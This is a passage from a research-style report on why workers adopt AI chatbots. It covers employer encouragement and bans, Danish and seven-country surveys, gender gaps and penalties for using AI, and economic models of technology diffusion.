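Two accountants with the same tasks can have very different access to AI. One has a paid chatbot, a training course and a manager who asks what she uses it for, while the other works on a computer that blocks ChatGPT. If only the first uses AI, the difference may have nothing to do with temperament.

### The parts of access

Access to AI at work has five parts: permission, tools, training, encouragement and price. A worker can have some without the others. A firm may allow AI but provide no tools, so that employees use free versions in a browser, or it may buy licenses but not encourage employees to use them. Permission means that using AI breaks no rule, while encouragement means that the firm asks people to use it, through a manager or a written policy.

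Employers can also change how risky AI is for a worker. In the earlier example of a cheap trial, a worker with an r of 2 refused because of a 2% chance of a visible mistake costing $20,000. If the employer promised to bear the cost of honest mistakes, the same worker would accept. Encouragement may therefore matter most to cautious workers, and risk attitude may affect adoption most where employers say nothing.

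Price explains little of the gap in AI adoption between the US and Europe. Bick and colleagues point out that a ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month in the US and about €20 plus tax in Europe, and that the basic versions of ChatGPT and Gemini are free in all seven countries they surveyed. Price is a bigger obstacle in poor countries, according to *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026), a review of research on adoption.

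Workers also need time to learn. Imas describes how Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant to one of its own divisions. Use jumped at launch, but daily use soon fell sharply because employees had no protected time to experiment.

### Who makes the decision

In *Diffusion of Innovations*, the sociologist Everett Rogers distinguished optional decisions, which people make for themselves, from authority decisions, which a few people with power make for everyone else. A teacher who opens her own ChatGPT account makes an optional decision, while a bank that sends every customer complaint through an AI system makes an authority decision. Often a firm buys licenses and each employee then decides whether to use one. Rogers called such choices contingent because people can make them only after someone else has decided.

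Workers can use AI in firms that have not adopted it, and Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that some US firms adopt AI that their workers do not use.

A worker's risk attitude affects adoption only if the worker has a choice. Suppose a company installs an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps by itself, to read invoices, match them with orders and prepare payments. The clerk who used to do this now approves the results. A cautious clerk may check the payments more carefully than a bold one, or look for another job, but both work with AI.

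Some employers use AI to manage people. In a 2024 survey of German employees by Arntz and colleagues, 3.3% said that AI regularly assigned their tasks and 2.5% that it determined their working hours. These workers' attitudes to risk did not affect whether AI entered their jobs.

### What held Danish workers back

Humlum and Vestergaard, in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, asked workers what kept them from using ChatGPT. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they and Denmark's national statistics office invited 100,000 workers in 11 occupations to a survey. They chose occupations with tasks that ChatGPT could speed up, such as teaching, journalism and software development. About 18,000 workers gave complete answers, which the economists linked to government records of pay, wealth and past jobs.

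By then, 41% of these workers had used ChatGPT for work, ranging from 65% of marketing professionals to 12% of financial advisors. Most workers saw its potential, and on average they thought it could halve the time they needed for about a third of their tasks. But they planned to use it within the next two weeks in only 23% of the cases where they expected it to save that much time. Among people who had never used ChatGPT, the share was 3.3%.

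Among people who thought a tool could halve their working time on a task but did not plan to use it, the most common reason was a need for training, given by 42%, while 36% said their employer restricted its use. Fewer than 9% said they feared losing their job to the technology or becoming dependent on it. Of the financial advisors who expected large time savings, 82% faced some such obstacle, compared with 35% of software developers. Restrictions were more common in jobs that involve sensitive information, such as finance and law.

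These answers support the view that access matters more than caution, but the stated need for training is hard to interpret. ChatGPT requires no special technical skill, and people who had already tried it were 28% less likely to name training as an obstacle. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some people who said they needed training were just reluctant to try the tool. Surveys that ask people for their reasons could therefore count caution as a lack of access.

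To test whether beliefs about ChatGPT's benefits affect its use, researchers showed a random group of participants expert estimates of how much time it could save on their own tasks. The participants' beliefs changed, and the change was still there two weeks later. But they barely changed their plans to use ChatGPT, and their actual use over those two weeks stayed the same.

This suggests that ignorance of the benefits was not the main obstacle. However, few workers could have arranged a training course or persuaded an employer to lift a ban in two weeks. The experiment also gave people no information about mistakes, data leaks or penalties, so it did not test whether perceived risk held them back.

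A lack of savings did not seem to affect whether Danish workers used ChatGPT. Among workers of the same occupation, age, experience, sex and pay, those with more wealth relative to their earnings were no more likely to have used it. Workers who earned twice as much as otherwise similar workers were about six percentage points more likely to have used it. Savings may matter more in countries with a weaker safety net than Denmark's.

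### From restriction to encouragement

Danish employers have since become much more welcoming of chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed the same 11 occupations again in late 2024 and received about 25,000 responses. This time they asked about all AI chatbots and what employers did about them. About 43% of workers had an employer who encouraged chatbots, another 21% had one who allowed them, and only about 6% had one who banned them. Where employers encouraged chatbots, 61% also provided a company version, 39% provided training and 29% provided both.

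Similar firms took different approaches to similar staff, so whether an employer encouraged a worker to use chatbots was partly a matter of luck. Younger, more productive and privately owned firms were slightly more likely to encourage chatbot use, but firms' observable characteristics accounted for only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement between workers in the same occupation.

The table compares workers who had one kind of support with workers who had none. The Danish figures come from late 2024 and the seven-country figures from the survey by Bick and colleagues in early 2026.

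| Employer's support | Danish workers who had ever used a chatbot at work | Workers in seven countries who use generative AI for their job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 10% |
| Tools only | 57% | 21% |
| Training only | 69% | No clear difference from none |
| Encouragement only | 76% | 47% |

The Danish figures are higher partly because the survey covered only occupations where chatbots can do a lot of the work, and because it counted anyone who had used one even once. Counting one-time users may also explain the disagreement about training. People usually try a chatbot during a course on chatbots, so training raises the share who have ever used one, even if they don't keep using it. Bick and colleagues asked whether people use AI for their job, and training did not predict this once they accounted for encouragement and tools.

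In Denmark, 93% of workers who had their employer's encouragement, a company chatbot and training had used a chatbot at work, and 28% used one every day. Only 7% of workers with no support used one every day. Most of this difference in daily use is because more of the supported workers had tried a chatbot. Among workers who had tried one, about 30% of those with full support used one daily, compared with 17% of those with none.

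Humlum and Vestergaard found that users reported smaller benefits when their employers offered training or a company chatbot without encouraging them to use AI. They suggest that some employers provide these to prevent misuse rather than to raise productivity. Training on what not to type into a chatbot could make cautious workers more cautious.

AI can create work even for people who don't use it. About 4% of Danish workers who had never used a chatbot said that chatbots had created new work for them. Among teachers who had never used one, the figure was 10%, mostly because they had to monitor and respond to students' use of AI.

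### The American lead

The seven-country survey also shows how much of the American lead over Europe could come from employers. The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition that Bick and colleagues used splits the gap into two parts. With workers sorted into groups g, such as occupations, the calculation is:

A_c − A_US = Σ (s_c,g − s_US,g) × a_US,g + Σ s_c,g × (a_c,g − a_US,g)

A is a country's adoption rate, s is the share of its workers in each group, and a is the adoption rate within the group. The first sum measures the part of the gap due to having different kinds of workers and firms, and the second measures the part due to similar workers using AI at different rates.

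Suppose half of American workers have office jobs, where 60% use AI, and half have manual jobs, where 20% do. Adoption is then 40%. In a European country, 40% of workers have office jobs, where 50% use AI, and the rest have manual jobs, where 15% do, so adoption is 29%. Four points of the 11-point gap arise because the European country has a smaller share of office jobs, and seven because its workers use AI less in both kinds of job.

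In the real data, the average adoption gap between the US and the six European countries was also about 11 points. Differences in the mix of workers and firms account for 55% of this, or about six points. Sweden would nearly match the US adoption rate if it had the same mix, while Britain would fall even further behind.

With employer encouragement included, the calculation accounts for more than 95% of the gap in five of the six countries and 67% in Britain. Encouragement alone accounts for 80% of the average gap. That share overlaps with the 55%, because employer encouragement varies by occupation and industry. In the US, 42% of employees had both encouragement and tools, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy. About 70% of French and Italian employees had no support, compared with 44% of Americans.

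Encouragement also predicts which individuals use AI. Within each country, age, sex and education explain 9–14% of the variation in use between workers. Adding occupation, industry and firm size raises this to 16–19%, and adding encouragement raises it to 42–47%. No other characteristic measured in these surveys explains nearly as much, and risk attitude would have to have a very strong influence to match it.

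### Cause or consequence

These comparisons do not show that encouragement makes people use AI. Employers may be responding to staff who already use it, and people who like AI may seek out employers who encourage it. Users may also pay more attention to what their employer says about AI, and this effect could be large.

Suppose every employer sends the same email encouraging AI use. The email has no effect, and 40% of workers use AI. Later, 70% of users remember the email but only 20% of non-users do. Among workers who report encouragement, 70% then use AI, compared with 20% of the rest. Reported encouragement would seem to explain 25% of the variation in AI use, about as much as it added in the seven-country survey.

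Humlum and Vestergaard checked whether faulty memory explained their results by replacing each worker's report of the employer's policy with coworkers' reports. Coworkers mostly agreed with each other, and the results held. The results also held among people with the same mix of tasks, so differences in work do not explain them either. But coworkers' reports cannot rule out that a manager began to encourage chatbots after seeing the whole office use them.

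Bick and colleagues have some evidence against the idea that AI enthusiasts simply gather at certain firms. Workers who said their employer rewards good performance and acts on poor performance were more likely to use AI, but this link disappeared when the economists accounted for encouragement, tools and training. If ambitious people at such firms were finding AI by themselves, the link should have remained. The economists still describe their evidence as correlational.

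Randomized trials could settle the matter, but most measure what AI does for people who use it, not who would choose to use it. According to Imas, researchers usually give AI to a random group of workers, often with a set task and instructions, and then measure how much more they produce. An exception is a trial in which Dillon and colleagues offered Microsoft Copilot to workers at random. Humlum and Vestergaard report that take-up in this trial depended strongly on the worker's firm. Because the offers were random, keener workers getting the tool first cannot explain this. But the trial did not randomize firms' practices, so it does not show which of them mattered.

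Researchers could test the effect of encouragement directly by giving every team in a company the same AI tools and encouraging a randomly chosen half of the teams to use them. If they also measured risk attitudes beforehand, they could see whether encouragement has more effect on cautious people.

### Workers who find their own tools

Many workers use AI tools that their employer did not introduce. Arntz and colleagues asked their German respondents about AI of all kinds, including translation software and robots. In 2024, 64% used AI at work at least occasionally, but only about a third of these users said their employer had introduced the tool they considered most important. The economists call use formal if the employer introduced that tool and informal otherwise. Informal use does not necessarily break any rule, and informal users may also have tools from their employer.

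About 45% of formal users used AI often or always, compared with 23% of informal users. Formal users were a third of all users, so they made up about half of the regular ones. Among types of tool, the gap was widest for specialized ones, such as those that produce diagnoses, which about 50% of formal users and 30% of informal users had used. This may be because a hospital has to buy and approve diagnostic software, while a worker can start using ChatGPT alone.

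Formal users were also about eight percentage points more likely to have taken a training course. That difference disappeared among people in the same workplace, so formal users seem to work for employers that offer more training. Within the same workplace, formal users still used AI more and reported larger productivity gains.

Formal and informal use of AI both rose fastest among people with more education and more complex jobs, so employers did not bring in a different kind of worker. Giving people tools may therefore deepen use without closing the gaps between groups.

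This survey also measured personality, so it is one of the few that can compare temperament with other influences. Workers who scored higher on openness to experience or extraversion were about 2.5 percentage points more likely to have increased their use of AI since 2019. University graduates and qualified master craftspeople or technicians were 10 to 15 points more likely to have done so than people with no qualification. This suggests that temperament has a real but fairly small effect, although openness is not the same as a taste for risk. Caution should matter most when workers choose their own tools, so its effect is unlikely to be much larger where the employer decides.

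### Managers as gatekeepers

Employers' decisions reach most workers through a manager, whose own worries can affect a whole team. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, using an online experiment in November 2025 with about 2,000 managers in the US and Britain. More than 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI, and about three-quarters said their teams used it at least weekly.

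Each manager watched one of three two-minute videos, chosen at random. One presented research on AI's benefits for productivity, one presented evidence that it could replace workers, and one gave neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then said whether they intended to adopt AI, recommend it and hire staff.

A video about job losses lowered managers' intentions to adopt and recommend AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations compared with a neutral video. About two in three managers who saw it scored below the average of those who saw the neutral one. The job-loss video made managers see AI as less beneficial and riskier, and the two changes contributed about equally to the drop. These managers also became less inclined to hire, so they were not planning to hire people instead of using AI. A video about productivity made no difference on average, though it made managers with little experience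 of AI more willing to recommend AI.

Because the managers were randomly assigned to videos, the information caused the changes. But the researchers measured intentions minutes after a video, and the Danish experiment shows that people can change their beliefs without changing what they do. The videos probably changed how much risk managers perceived, since two minutes of information is unlikely to change anyone's willingness to take risks. If the effect lasts, news about job losses could worry managers and so slow adoption even among workers who are not worried themselves.

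Managers also affect whether workers take part in training. Imas describes research by Diaz and colleagues at a carmaker, a restaurant chain and a retailer. When a manager whose previous team had done a lot of training took over a team that had done little, the new team's participation rose within weeks. The training was not specifically about AI, but managers would probably affect participation in AI courses in the same way.

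Workers can also obstruct adoption decisions made by management. Merritt and colleagues cite a study by Atkin and colleagues of soccer-ball factories in Pakistan, where workers misled the owners about a technology that would have cut costs, and few factories adopted it. Management decisions therefore reduce the influence of workers' attitudes but don't remove it.

### After a firm buys licenses

Software engineers still have considerable choice about whether to use AI tools after their employer adopts them. Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, studied 100,000 engineers at 500 companies using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. According to Imas, they found that only about half of the engineers had started using AI coding tools 18 months after their firm adopted them. The engineers all worked in the same field and their firms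 paid for the tools, so occupation and price can explain little of the difference between those who started using them and those who didn't.

Some of the other half may not have had a license. In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton date a firm's adoption from when it starts using a business license for GitHub Copilot or Cursor, two coding assistants, so a company that began with a trial for one small team would count as an adopter from that day. Small trials do not appear to have been the norm in a different sample of firms, though. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) reports that 62% of these firms had Copilot by mid-2025 and that those that did generally gave licenses to most of their technical staff.

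Many engineers therefore probably had a license but didn't use it. They may have lacked time to learn the tool, encouragement or suitable work, or they may have distrusted the code it produced. That distrust could come partly from caution and partly from a sound judgment that the tool was not yet good enough.

Trying a tool and keeping it are also separate decisions, and *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's engineers, analyzes them separately. It counts engineers as staying with the tool if they use it on at least five of the first 14 days. Caution should matter most before the first try, when engineers know least about the tool. Those who try it and give up have learned something about its value, and encouraging them to take more risks would not address their reason for stopping.

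The finding that only half had started may also be out of date. Jellyfish's *From Hype to Impact* reports that by October 2025 most companies had passed 90% adoption on a measure based on coding time. Chen and Stratton used a different measure, so comparing the two figures does not show how many of the slower engineers caught up. If most of them did, whatever held them back only delayed their adoption.

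## Why men and women differ even with equal access

In most surveys, women use generative AI less than men. People often put this down to caution, because women are slightly more risk averse on average. Testing that explanation fairly means comparing men and women who do the same work and can use the same tools. Researchers have done this in several countries.

### The size of the gap

*Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) pooled 18 studies covering 143,008 people in 25 countries. Women had 22% lower odds of using generative AI than men, according to an essay in Stanford Social Innovation Review. Odds are the number of users for every non-user, so if 50% of men use AI, 22% lower odds means that about 44% of women do.

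Three of the same researchers have since gathered 76 sources from more than 100 countries. Ethier (2026), in *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging*, reported that 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI, among about 319,000 people in studies that gave figures for both. The headline's 22% means men were 22% more likely to use it, a different measure from the earlier 22%. In the new data, women's odds of using it were about 29% lower than men's.

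The pooled figures include old surveys, so they probably overstate today's gap. The researchers found that the gap had narrowed over time but had stayed at around 16% since early 2025.

### Whether the gap is closing

Usage records suggest that ChatGPT's own gender gap has closed. OpenAI sorted users by whether their names were typically male or female. As many as 80% of users may have been men in the first weeks after launch, according to Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025). Munis (2026), in *Women are avoiding the very technology that threatens them most*, reported that the share of users with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by July 2025.

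Names are a rough guide to gender, and these figures count users of one chatbot for any purpose. Jackson (2025), in *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds*, estimated lower shares, with women making up 42% of visitors to ChatGPT's website and 31% of visitors to Claude's.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) allows a comparison by how people use chatbots. Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026.

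| Use of AI chatbots by US adults | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever, 2024 | 39% | 28% | 11 points |
| Ever, 2026 | 50% | 47% | 3 points |
| Every day, 2026 | 27% | 20% | 7 points |
| For tasks at work, 2026 (employed adults) | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
| For fun or entertainment, 2026 | 28% | 22% | 6 points |

The question changed slightly between the two years, but the gap between men and women in ever using a chatbot has clearly shrunk. The gap in daily use is wider, with about 54% of male chatbot users using one every day, compared with 43% of female users. Men and women were equally likely to use ChatGPT, but men were nine percentage points more likely to use Gemini and Copilot.

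Women remain more pessimistic than men about AI. In the same survey, 33% of women expected AI to affect them negatively over the next 20 years and 17% expected a positive effect, while men were almost evenly split. Even so, nearly half of American women use chatbots, though pessimism may limit how often they do. Caution could also have delayed their adoption, since cautious people might start two years late and then catch up.

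The gap also varies by country and age. In the 2024 survey of 35 European countries, women were 4.1 percentage points less likely than men to use AI at work. That is a large gap given that only 12% of workers used it, and implies rates of roughly 14% for men and 10% for women. Henseke's *From Exposure to Adoption* notes that later research found much smaller differences by late 2025, so part of the European gap may have come from women adopting AI later than men.

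In Italy, the gap grows with age. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) estimates that women aged 18 to 34 were 5 points less likely than men of that age to use generative AI, and women aged 65 and over were 17.3 points less likely. These estimates account for education, income and experience with other language technology. Most Italians over 65 have retired, so workplace rules cannot explain why the gap is widest at that age.

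### Men and women in the same job

Occupation accounts for only a small part of the gap among Danish workers. In their first survey, Humlum and Vestergaard found that women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. The gap was 14 points when they also accounted for age, experience, pay and wealth, and 12 points between coworkers at the same workplace with similar tasks.

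The European survey gave a similar result. Accounting for education, seniority, employment status, industry and workplace size reduced the gap only from 4.1 to 4.0 points. Based on their education and experience, women would be expected to use AI more than men, so some of the gap is hidden until a model accounts for these factors. The gap was concentrated in the jobs most exposed to AI, partly because hardly anyone of either sex uses it in the least exposed jobs.

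Danish men and women expected similar time savings from ChatGPT, but women were less sure of their estimates, describing themselves as uncertain about 59% of tasks, compared with 48% for men. That uncertainty could lower use among people who dislike unknown odds, but accounting for it reduced the gap in use between similar male and female coworkers by only about 1.4 points.

Among women who expected large time savings but did not plan to use ChatGPT, 45% said they needed training. Men more often cited employer restrictions or confidential data, so bans do not seem to explain why women used it less. The stated need for training could partly reflect reluctance to try the tool, so it remains unclear what deterred women.

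### The same offer to everyone

According to Emerging Europe's *Mind the AI gender gap*, Otis and colleagues also invited about 17,000 entrepreneurs in Kenya to use ChatGPT and gave them all free access and instructions. Women were still about 13% less likely than men to engage with it. If 50% of the men had engaged, 43.5% of the women would have.

The offer gave everyone the same price and basic instructions, but entrepreneurs could still differ in free time, earlier experience or type of business, any of which might make ChatGPT less useful or harder to learn. They have no employer to ban the tool, so the gap between men and women can arise without workplace rules. To measure how much access matters, researchers would need to know the gap among similar entrepreneurs who did not get the offer.

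### Familiarity

Women may use AI less because they know less about it. Aldasoro, Armantier and colleagues (2024), in *The gen AI gender gap*, studied 890 American heads of household who answered the February 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey in which men were 13 points more likely than women to have used generative AI. When people rated their knowledge of it from 1 to 7, men averaged 3.40 and women 2.71.

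In the economists' model, the gap between men and women fell from 12.5 points to 10.4 when they accounted for income, education, age, race and similar characteristics. Adding views on privacy and trust cut it to 7.5 points, while adding expected economic gains and losses instead cut it to 8.4. Adding self-rated knowledge cut it to half a point. Knowledge accounted for about 74% of the part of the gap that these three sets of answers explained, in a calculation that does not depend on the order in which the factors are added.

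As Aldasoro and colleagues acknowledge, this does not show that teaching women about AI would close the gap, because people also learn about AI by using it. Suppose every user rates their knowledge at 5 and every non-user at 2. Comparing people with the same rating would then compare users only with users and non-users only with non-users, so the gap would vanish even though knowledge had caused none of it.

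However, the difference in use alone could hardly explain the difference in self-rated knowledge. For a 13-percentage-point gap in use to produce a 0.69-point gap in average ratings, users would have to rate themselves more than five points higher than non-users on a scale from 1 to 7. Something else must contribute, such as how often people use AI, what they have read about it or how confidently they judge themselves.

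Women were warier of AI than men in some ways but not others. Women and men were equally worried about data breaches and data abuse. Compared with men, women trusted AI less relative to human experts, especially on medical matters. On average, they saw a smaller chance that AI would make them more productive (19%, compared with 26% for men), but also a slightly smaller chance that they would lose their job to it (8%, compared with 11%). Women may therefore have used AI less because they expected it to affect them less.

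### Rules and the fear of cheating

Comparing students in the same program is another way to hold the work constant. Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, surveyed 595 students at a Norwegian business school between November 2023 and April 2024. The school offers a single program with few optional courses, so men and women had nearly the same assignments. About 76% of men and 61% of women used tools such as ChatGPT at least occasionally, and 23% of men and 11% of women paid for a subscription.

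Men and women judged the tools differently. Half of the women and 64% of the men disagreed that using ChatGPT to help solve an assignment was cheating. When its first answer was poor, 55% of women and 71% of men usually tried at least twice more. But 63% of each sex trusted an answer the researchers showed them, and about three-quarters of each thought saving time was a main advantage.

The researchers also found that men reported being more willing to take risks. They then tested how much of the gap in AI use different sets of factors could explain.

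| Facts the model accounts for | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 15.0 points |
| Year of study, grades, and attitudes to risk and waiting | 7.4 points |
| Enjoyment, difficulty and persistence | 5.0 points |
| Views on cheating, usefulness and trust, and overconfidence | 3.4 points |
| Use by friends, classmates and professors | 8.0 points |
| All of these | 0.8 points |

No single set of facts about the students accounted for the whole gap. Accounting for the set that includes risk attitude halved it, but that set also includes year of study, which made a big difference. Only 34% of women on the first-year course used AI regularly, compared with at least 85% of women in later years. Risk attitude may therefore have contributed little to the drop. When the researchers used a statistical procedure to find the strongest predictors of use, these included enjoyment of the tool and beliefs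 about how many classmates used it, but not risk attitude.

Many of these facts could result from using AI as well as cause it. Students who often use ChatGPT may come to enjoy it, get better at it and stop seeing it as cheating.

The same survey included an experiment that avoids this problem. Each student imagined taking a course on environmental policy. For a random half, the professor explicitly allowed ChatGPT, and for the rest the professor banned it. When the professor allowed it, 87.3% of men and 82.8% of women said they were likely to use it, a gap that could be due to chance. When the professor banned it, the shares were 66.7% and 45.6%. The ban reduced intended use by 21 percentage points among men and 37 among women.

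Women's stronger reaction to the ban did not shrink when Carvajal and colleagues accounted for students' attitudes to risk. Women's greater risk aversion therefore does not seem to explain it, although a survey question measures risk attitudes imprecisely. The researchers suggest that women may be more inclined to follow rules. But the course was hypothetical, and some women may have been less willing than men to admit that they would break a rule, even in an anonymous survey.

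Women with the best grades reacted most strongly, and they also used AI much less. Among women in the top three-fifths by admission grade, fewer than 55% were regular users, compared with 88% in the bottom two-fifths, while men's use was high at every level. These figures are uncertain because only 145 women gave their grades. One possible explanation is that top students have more to lose from an accusation of cheating and less to gain from help with assignments, so using AI less would make sense even if they were no more risk averse than others.

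Students without a clear rule may guess that AI is off limits. The school had no AI policy until it published guidelines in December 2023. There was a gender gap in constant use among students surveyed before then but not among those surveyed afterwards, though the later group was small. At work, the lack of a clear employer policy could also deter women more than men.

### Penalties for using AI

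Women may also have more to lose when colleagues find out that they use AI. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which engineers reviewed identical code. The researchers randomly varied the author's stated gender and whether they said the author had used AI. Reviewers rated the author's competence 9% lower on average when they believed AI had helped.

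LeadDev reported that, in a study of more than 1,000 engineers, the competence penalty for using AI was 6% for men and 13% for women. Men who did not use AI themselves rated women who did 26% lower. Reviewers rated the quality of men's and women's work the same, according to HR Reporter's *Competence penalty*, so the penalty concerned the person and not the code. Some accounts, including the one in Stanford Social Innovation Review, wrongly present the 9% average penalty for using AI as a gap between women and men.

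A test with résumés gave a similar result. Reviewers saw the same résumé under the name Emily or James and knew that AI had helped write it. Fortune (2026) reported that they were 22% more likely to question Emily's trustworthiness than James's, and twice as likely to doubt her competence.

Among 11,897 engineers in the coding study who had adopted an AI tool, the median woman had sent 222 prompts and the median man 327, according to Dataconomy's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025). But the effect size was only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so knowing an engineer's sex would barely help predict how much they used the tool. The usage records also do not show that fear of a penalty caused the difference.

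AI skills can also help women. Carvajal and colleagues also asked 1,143 Norwegian managers to rate invented job candidates. Women with top grades scored 7.6% higher if their profile listed expertise in generative AI instead of Microsoft Office, while men gained nothing. The researchers suggest that managers learn more from the skill when a woman has it because they expect women to use AI less. The result may differ from that of the coding experiment because listing AI as a skill adds to a candidate's abilities, whereas getting AI's help with a task can suggest that the person could not do it alone.

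In a second experiment, the managers chose which of two workers to promote. Both did equally good work, but one took six days and the other eight. When the managers did not know how the faster worker had done it, 74% chose that worker. When they learned that the worker had used AI, only 56% did. Among managers whose companies did not encourage AI, the drop was about 23 points. Among those whose companies did, it was about 8 points, which could be due to chance. Employers may therefore be able to reduce the penalty by making clear that they approve of AI.

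### A trait or a response to circumstances

Unequal penalties can make people with the same risk attitude behave differently. In the earlier example of a cheap trial, a worker has an even chance of gaining $3,000 or losing $2,000. Suppose colleagues will notice that the worker used AI, and each percentage point off the worker's competence rating costs $60 in lost bonuses. The penalties found in the coding experiment would cost a man $360 and a woman $780. The trial is worth $140 on average to a man and −$280 to a woman, so a risk-neutral man should try the tool and a risk-neutral woman should not. The same is true of a man and a woman who both have an r of 2, for whom the trial is worth about $15 and −$406.

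A survey would record this woman as cautious and as seeing AI as risky. She would be right that it is riskier for her, and being bolder would cost her money. Mara Bolis, who founded the AI adoption lab First Prompt, makes a similar argument in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describing women's hesitancy as "risk awareness" instead of risk aversion. In this report's terms, she is claiming that women have good reason to perceive more risk.

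Both explanations could be partly true, since an uncertain penalty usually deters risk-averse people more than others. But they predict different results in some tests.

| Test | If women's risk attitude causes the gap | If penalties cause the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Measure risk attitude before people get AI, then compare men and women with the same score | Gap disappears | Gap remains |
| Randomly let some workers use AI without colleagues or managers knowing | Gap remains | Gap narrows |
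| Follow workers who move to an employer that welcomes AI | Women remain behind equally cautious men's bolder colleagues | Women catch up with men |

The first test needs a good measure of risk attitude, because a noisy one would leave part of the gap unexplained even if risk attitude caused all of it. The second needs the same tool, training and tasks for everyone. Researchers could also look at groups other than women. The coding experiment found a larger penalty for older workers too, so if penalties matter, hiding AI use should encourage older men to use it as well.

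No existing study has run these tests in a workplace. The Norwegian experiment comes closest, and its results suggest that the gap reflects circumstances more than a fixed trait, because permission from a professor nearly closed it. Workplace penalties cannot be the whole explanation, because American men are also more likely than women to use chatbots for fun, when no manager is watching, and the gap among Italians is widest after retirement age.

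## How gaps between early and late adopters open and close

Between 2024 and 2026, the share of American women who had ever used a chatbot nearly caught up with the share of men. Over part of the same period, European workers fell further behind Americans in using AI for their jobs. Whether a late group catches up depends on why it started late and on how many of its members will ever want the technology. Economists and sociologists call the spread of a technology through a population diffusion. Adoption typically follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

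### Hybrid corn

The best-known example is hybrid corn, a cross between unlike strains that yields more than either parent. Seed companies began selling it on a large scale in the early 1930s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to its use in each state and farming district. The curve can be written as:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

P is the share of corn land planted with hybrids in year t. K is the ceiling, the share that hybrids eventually reach, b is the growth rate, and t₀ is the year when use reaches half of the ceiling. In this model, places differ only in when hybrids arrived, how quickly farmers switched and how much of the corn land hybrids eventually covered.

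Farmers in Iowa planted hybrid corn earlier than farmers in Alabama. Griliches traced late starts to the supply of seed, because breeders had to develop hybrids suited to each area and seed companies entered the most profitable markets first. He attributed much of the difference in how fast hybrids spread, and how widely they were eventually planted, to how much farmers gained by switching. Many Alabama farmers had no suitable seed in the late 1930s, so their later adoption does not by itself show that they were more cautious.

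Griliches's curve shows how use grew but not why an individual farmer waited. The farmer might not have heard of hybrid corn, might have gained too little from it, or might have wanted to see a neighbor's harvest first. Each reason corresponds to a different model of diffusion.

### Contagion

In a contagion model, people adopt a technology when they come into contact with someone who uses it or hear of it from an outside source such as an advertisement. Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, gives the standard version, which Frank Bass proposed in 1969 for new products:

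dp/dt = (λp + γ)(1 − p)

Here p is the share of people who have adopted the technology, λ is the rate at which they pass it on, and γ is the rate at which people learn of it from outside. The last term, 1 − p, is the share who have not yet adopted it.

If γ is zero, adoption follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. If λ is also 0.8 a year, adoption grows by 7 percentage points a year when 10% of people have adopted, by 20 points when half have, and by 7 points again when 90% have. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because few people are left to persuade. If λ is zero and people hear only from outside, adoption grows fastest at the start, so there is no S-curve.

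This model assumes that people hold back because they lack information, so risk attitude has no obvious place in it. Geroski's survey of the field, *Models of Technology Diffusion* (2000), calls this model the most common explanation of the S-curve. It fits chatbots poorly, at least in Denmark, where telling workers how much time ChatGPT could save them did not make them use it more.

### Thresholds

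The main alternative in Geroski's survey is the probit model, in which everyone may know about a technology but people want it at different times. The model from Bick and colleagues, with F as the distribution of workers' adoption costs, is of this kind. If the gain, g, changes over time, the adoption rate becomes:

p(t) = F(g(t))

Suppose the weekly cost of using an AI tool varies across workers along a bell curve, with an average of $50 and a standard deviation of $20. The tool starts out worthless, and its weekly value rises by $10 each year. After three years 16% of workers use it, after five years 50% and after seven years 84%. Adoption follows an S-curve even though no worker copies another. According to Cabral's *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, the economist Paul David showed in 1969 that differences between adopters could produce such a curve.

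Risk attitude counts as part of the cost of adopting. If caution adds $5 a week to the average cost in one group, that group reaches every level of adoption half a year later than the other, and the gap between them peaks at about 10 percentage points. If the tool improved twice as fast, the delay would shrink to three months, but the gap would still peak at about 10 points. If the tool stopped improving when it was worth $60 a week, the gap would become permanent, with adoption stopping at 69% in the bolder group and 60% in the more cautious one.

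Thresholds can also be social, so that a person adopts once enough others have. The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied such models in 1978, and one of his examples can be adapted to an office of 100 people. One person will use AI whatever the others do, another will use it once one colleague does, another once two do, and so on up to someone who waits for 99. Everyone ends up using it. If the person who was waiting for one colleague waits for two instead, nobody follows the first user and adoption stops at 1%. The two offices are almost equally cautious, but their adoption rates differ by 99 points.

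Young writes this process as:

dp/dt = α[F(p) − p]

F(p) is now the share of people whose threshold is p or lower, and α is how quickly people act once enough others have adopted. Growth stops at the first point where F(p) equals p. In one of Young's examples, where thresholds follow a bell curve, adoption stops at 50%.

### Social learning

In a social learning model, people respond to how well a technology has worked for others, and not to how many others have it. Jensen's firms, which update their estimates as reports come in, are one example. In a simple version for a whole population, every user produces one favorable report a year, so the reports per person by time t add up to:

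E(t) = ∫₀ᵗ p(s) ds

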